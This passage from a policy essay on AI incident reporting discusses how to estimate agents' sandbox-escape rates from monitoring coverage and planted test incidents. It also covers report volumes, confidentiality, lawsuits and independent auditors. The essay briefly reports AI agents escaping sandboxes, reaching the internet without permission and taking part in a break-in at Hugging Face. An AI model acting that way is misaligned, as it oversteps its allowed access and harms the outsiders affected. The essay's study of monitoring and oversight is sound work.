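Suppose developer A finds ten sandbox escapes in 1 million runs, reviews every run and catches half of the planted escapes. Developer B finds two in 100,000 runs, reviews a random 10% and catches a fifth of the planted escapes. Dividing escapes found by total runs makes B's escape rate look twice as high as A's. Adjusting for the share of runs reviewed and the share of planted escapes caught gives one escape in 50,000 runs for A and one in 1,000 for B, a fiftyfold difference. Because B found only two escapes, its true rate could plausibly be from one in 8,000 to one in 280, but even the lowest figure is well above the estimate for A.

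Reporting these numbers would still require rules. A developer could halve its apparent incident rate per run by splitting each run in two, so reports should also include hours or actions, and should separate runs with internet access from sealed ones. Planted incidents may be easier to catch than real ones, which would make the estimated detection rate d too high and the estimated incident rate too low.

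### Too many reports, secrets and lawsuits

A rule that required companies to report every near miss could overwhelm the agency that receives the reports. Early in 2026, the monitor on Anthropic's internal coding agents flagged about 10,000 cases a week. At that rate, one use at one company would produce roughly half a million cases a year. A government office that received each case as a separate report would probably miss the few that mattered.

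Most of those flags were false alarms or minor, so developers could report them as weekly totals. They would need to file full reports only for confirmed events of certain kinds, such as an agent reaching an outside system without permission, even if it did no damage. The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's agents reaching the internet in May would both have qualified.

Reporting weekly totals takes little work once a monitor exists, and the short statement that SB 53 requires should be little burden. Investigations are expensive, and METR says a full one could take weeks or months. This is a reason to reserve them for the worst cases and publish basic facts earlier. Storing complete transcripts also costs money, but Anthropic could find its old break-ins only because it had kept the transcripts.

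Confidentiality is a harder problem because a transcript can contain customers' data, trade secrets or instructions for exploiting an unfixed flaw. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities with each other. This could warn Google about a flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited, but how the companies use the agreement is unclear, and businesses deciding whether to trust an agent don't see what is shared. As a compromise, companies could give regulators the full record confidentially and publish only the type of event, the safeguards that failed and the number of runs.

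The strongest objection is that lawsuits against one developer may lead lawyers at others to advise saying less. In October, California's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena as the company was disclosing more incidents (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The state sued on 16 November. It called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and accused OpenAI of misleading the public about how unsafe its products were (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

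Staying silent would have been a poor strategy for OpenAI because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. Companies are more tempted to stay silent about an incident when nobody outside knows of it. The RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a large developer's first failure to report. Large developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine would be less than 0.2% of that, and a lawsuit over the incident could easily cost more.

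Regulators could reduce this temptation by promising, as in aviation, not to use a company's prompt report of a near miss as evidence against it. They could still act on evidence found elsewhere, and victims could still sue. This protection should not cover incidents that harmed outsiders, or a company could escape responsibility by filing quickly.

### Auditors by the end of December

On 3 December 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline implements voluntary commitments the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to have chosen their auditors.

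Auditors could fill some of the gaps in the reporting laws. They could read a random sample of transcripts, plant test incidents, and check whether staff passed on what they noticed. They could also ask who had approved restarting a test after an alert. Before August, an audit that only compared Anthropic's reports with its incident log would have found nothing wrong with its handling of the January break-in, because the break-in was in neither.

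An auditor also needs to be able to deliver bad news to the company that hired it. California has passed two laws that could help. One creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and the other sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the governor has ordered agencies to speed up work on both. The state's November recommendations would require independent testing during training, development and deployment, so a developer could no longer avoid it by leaving a voluntary agreement.
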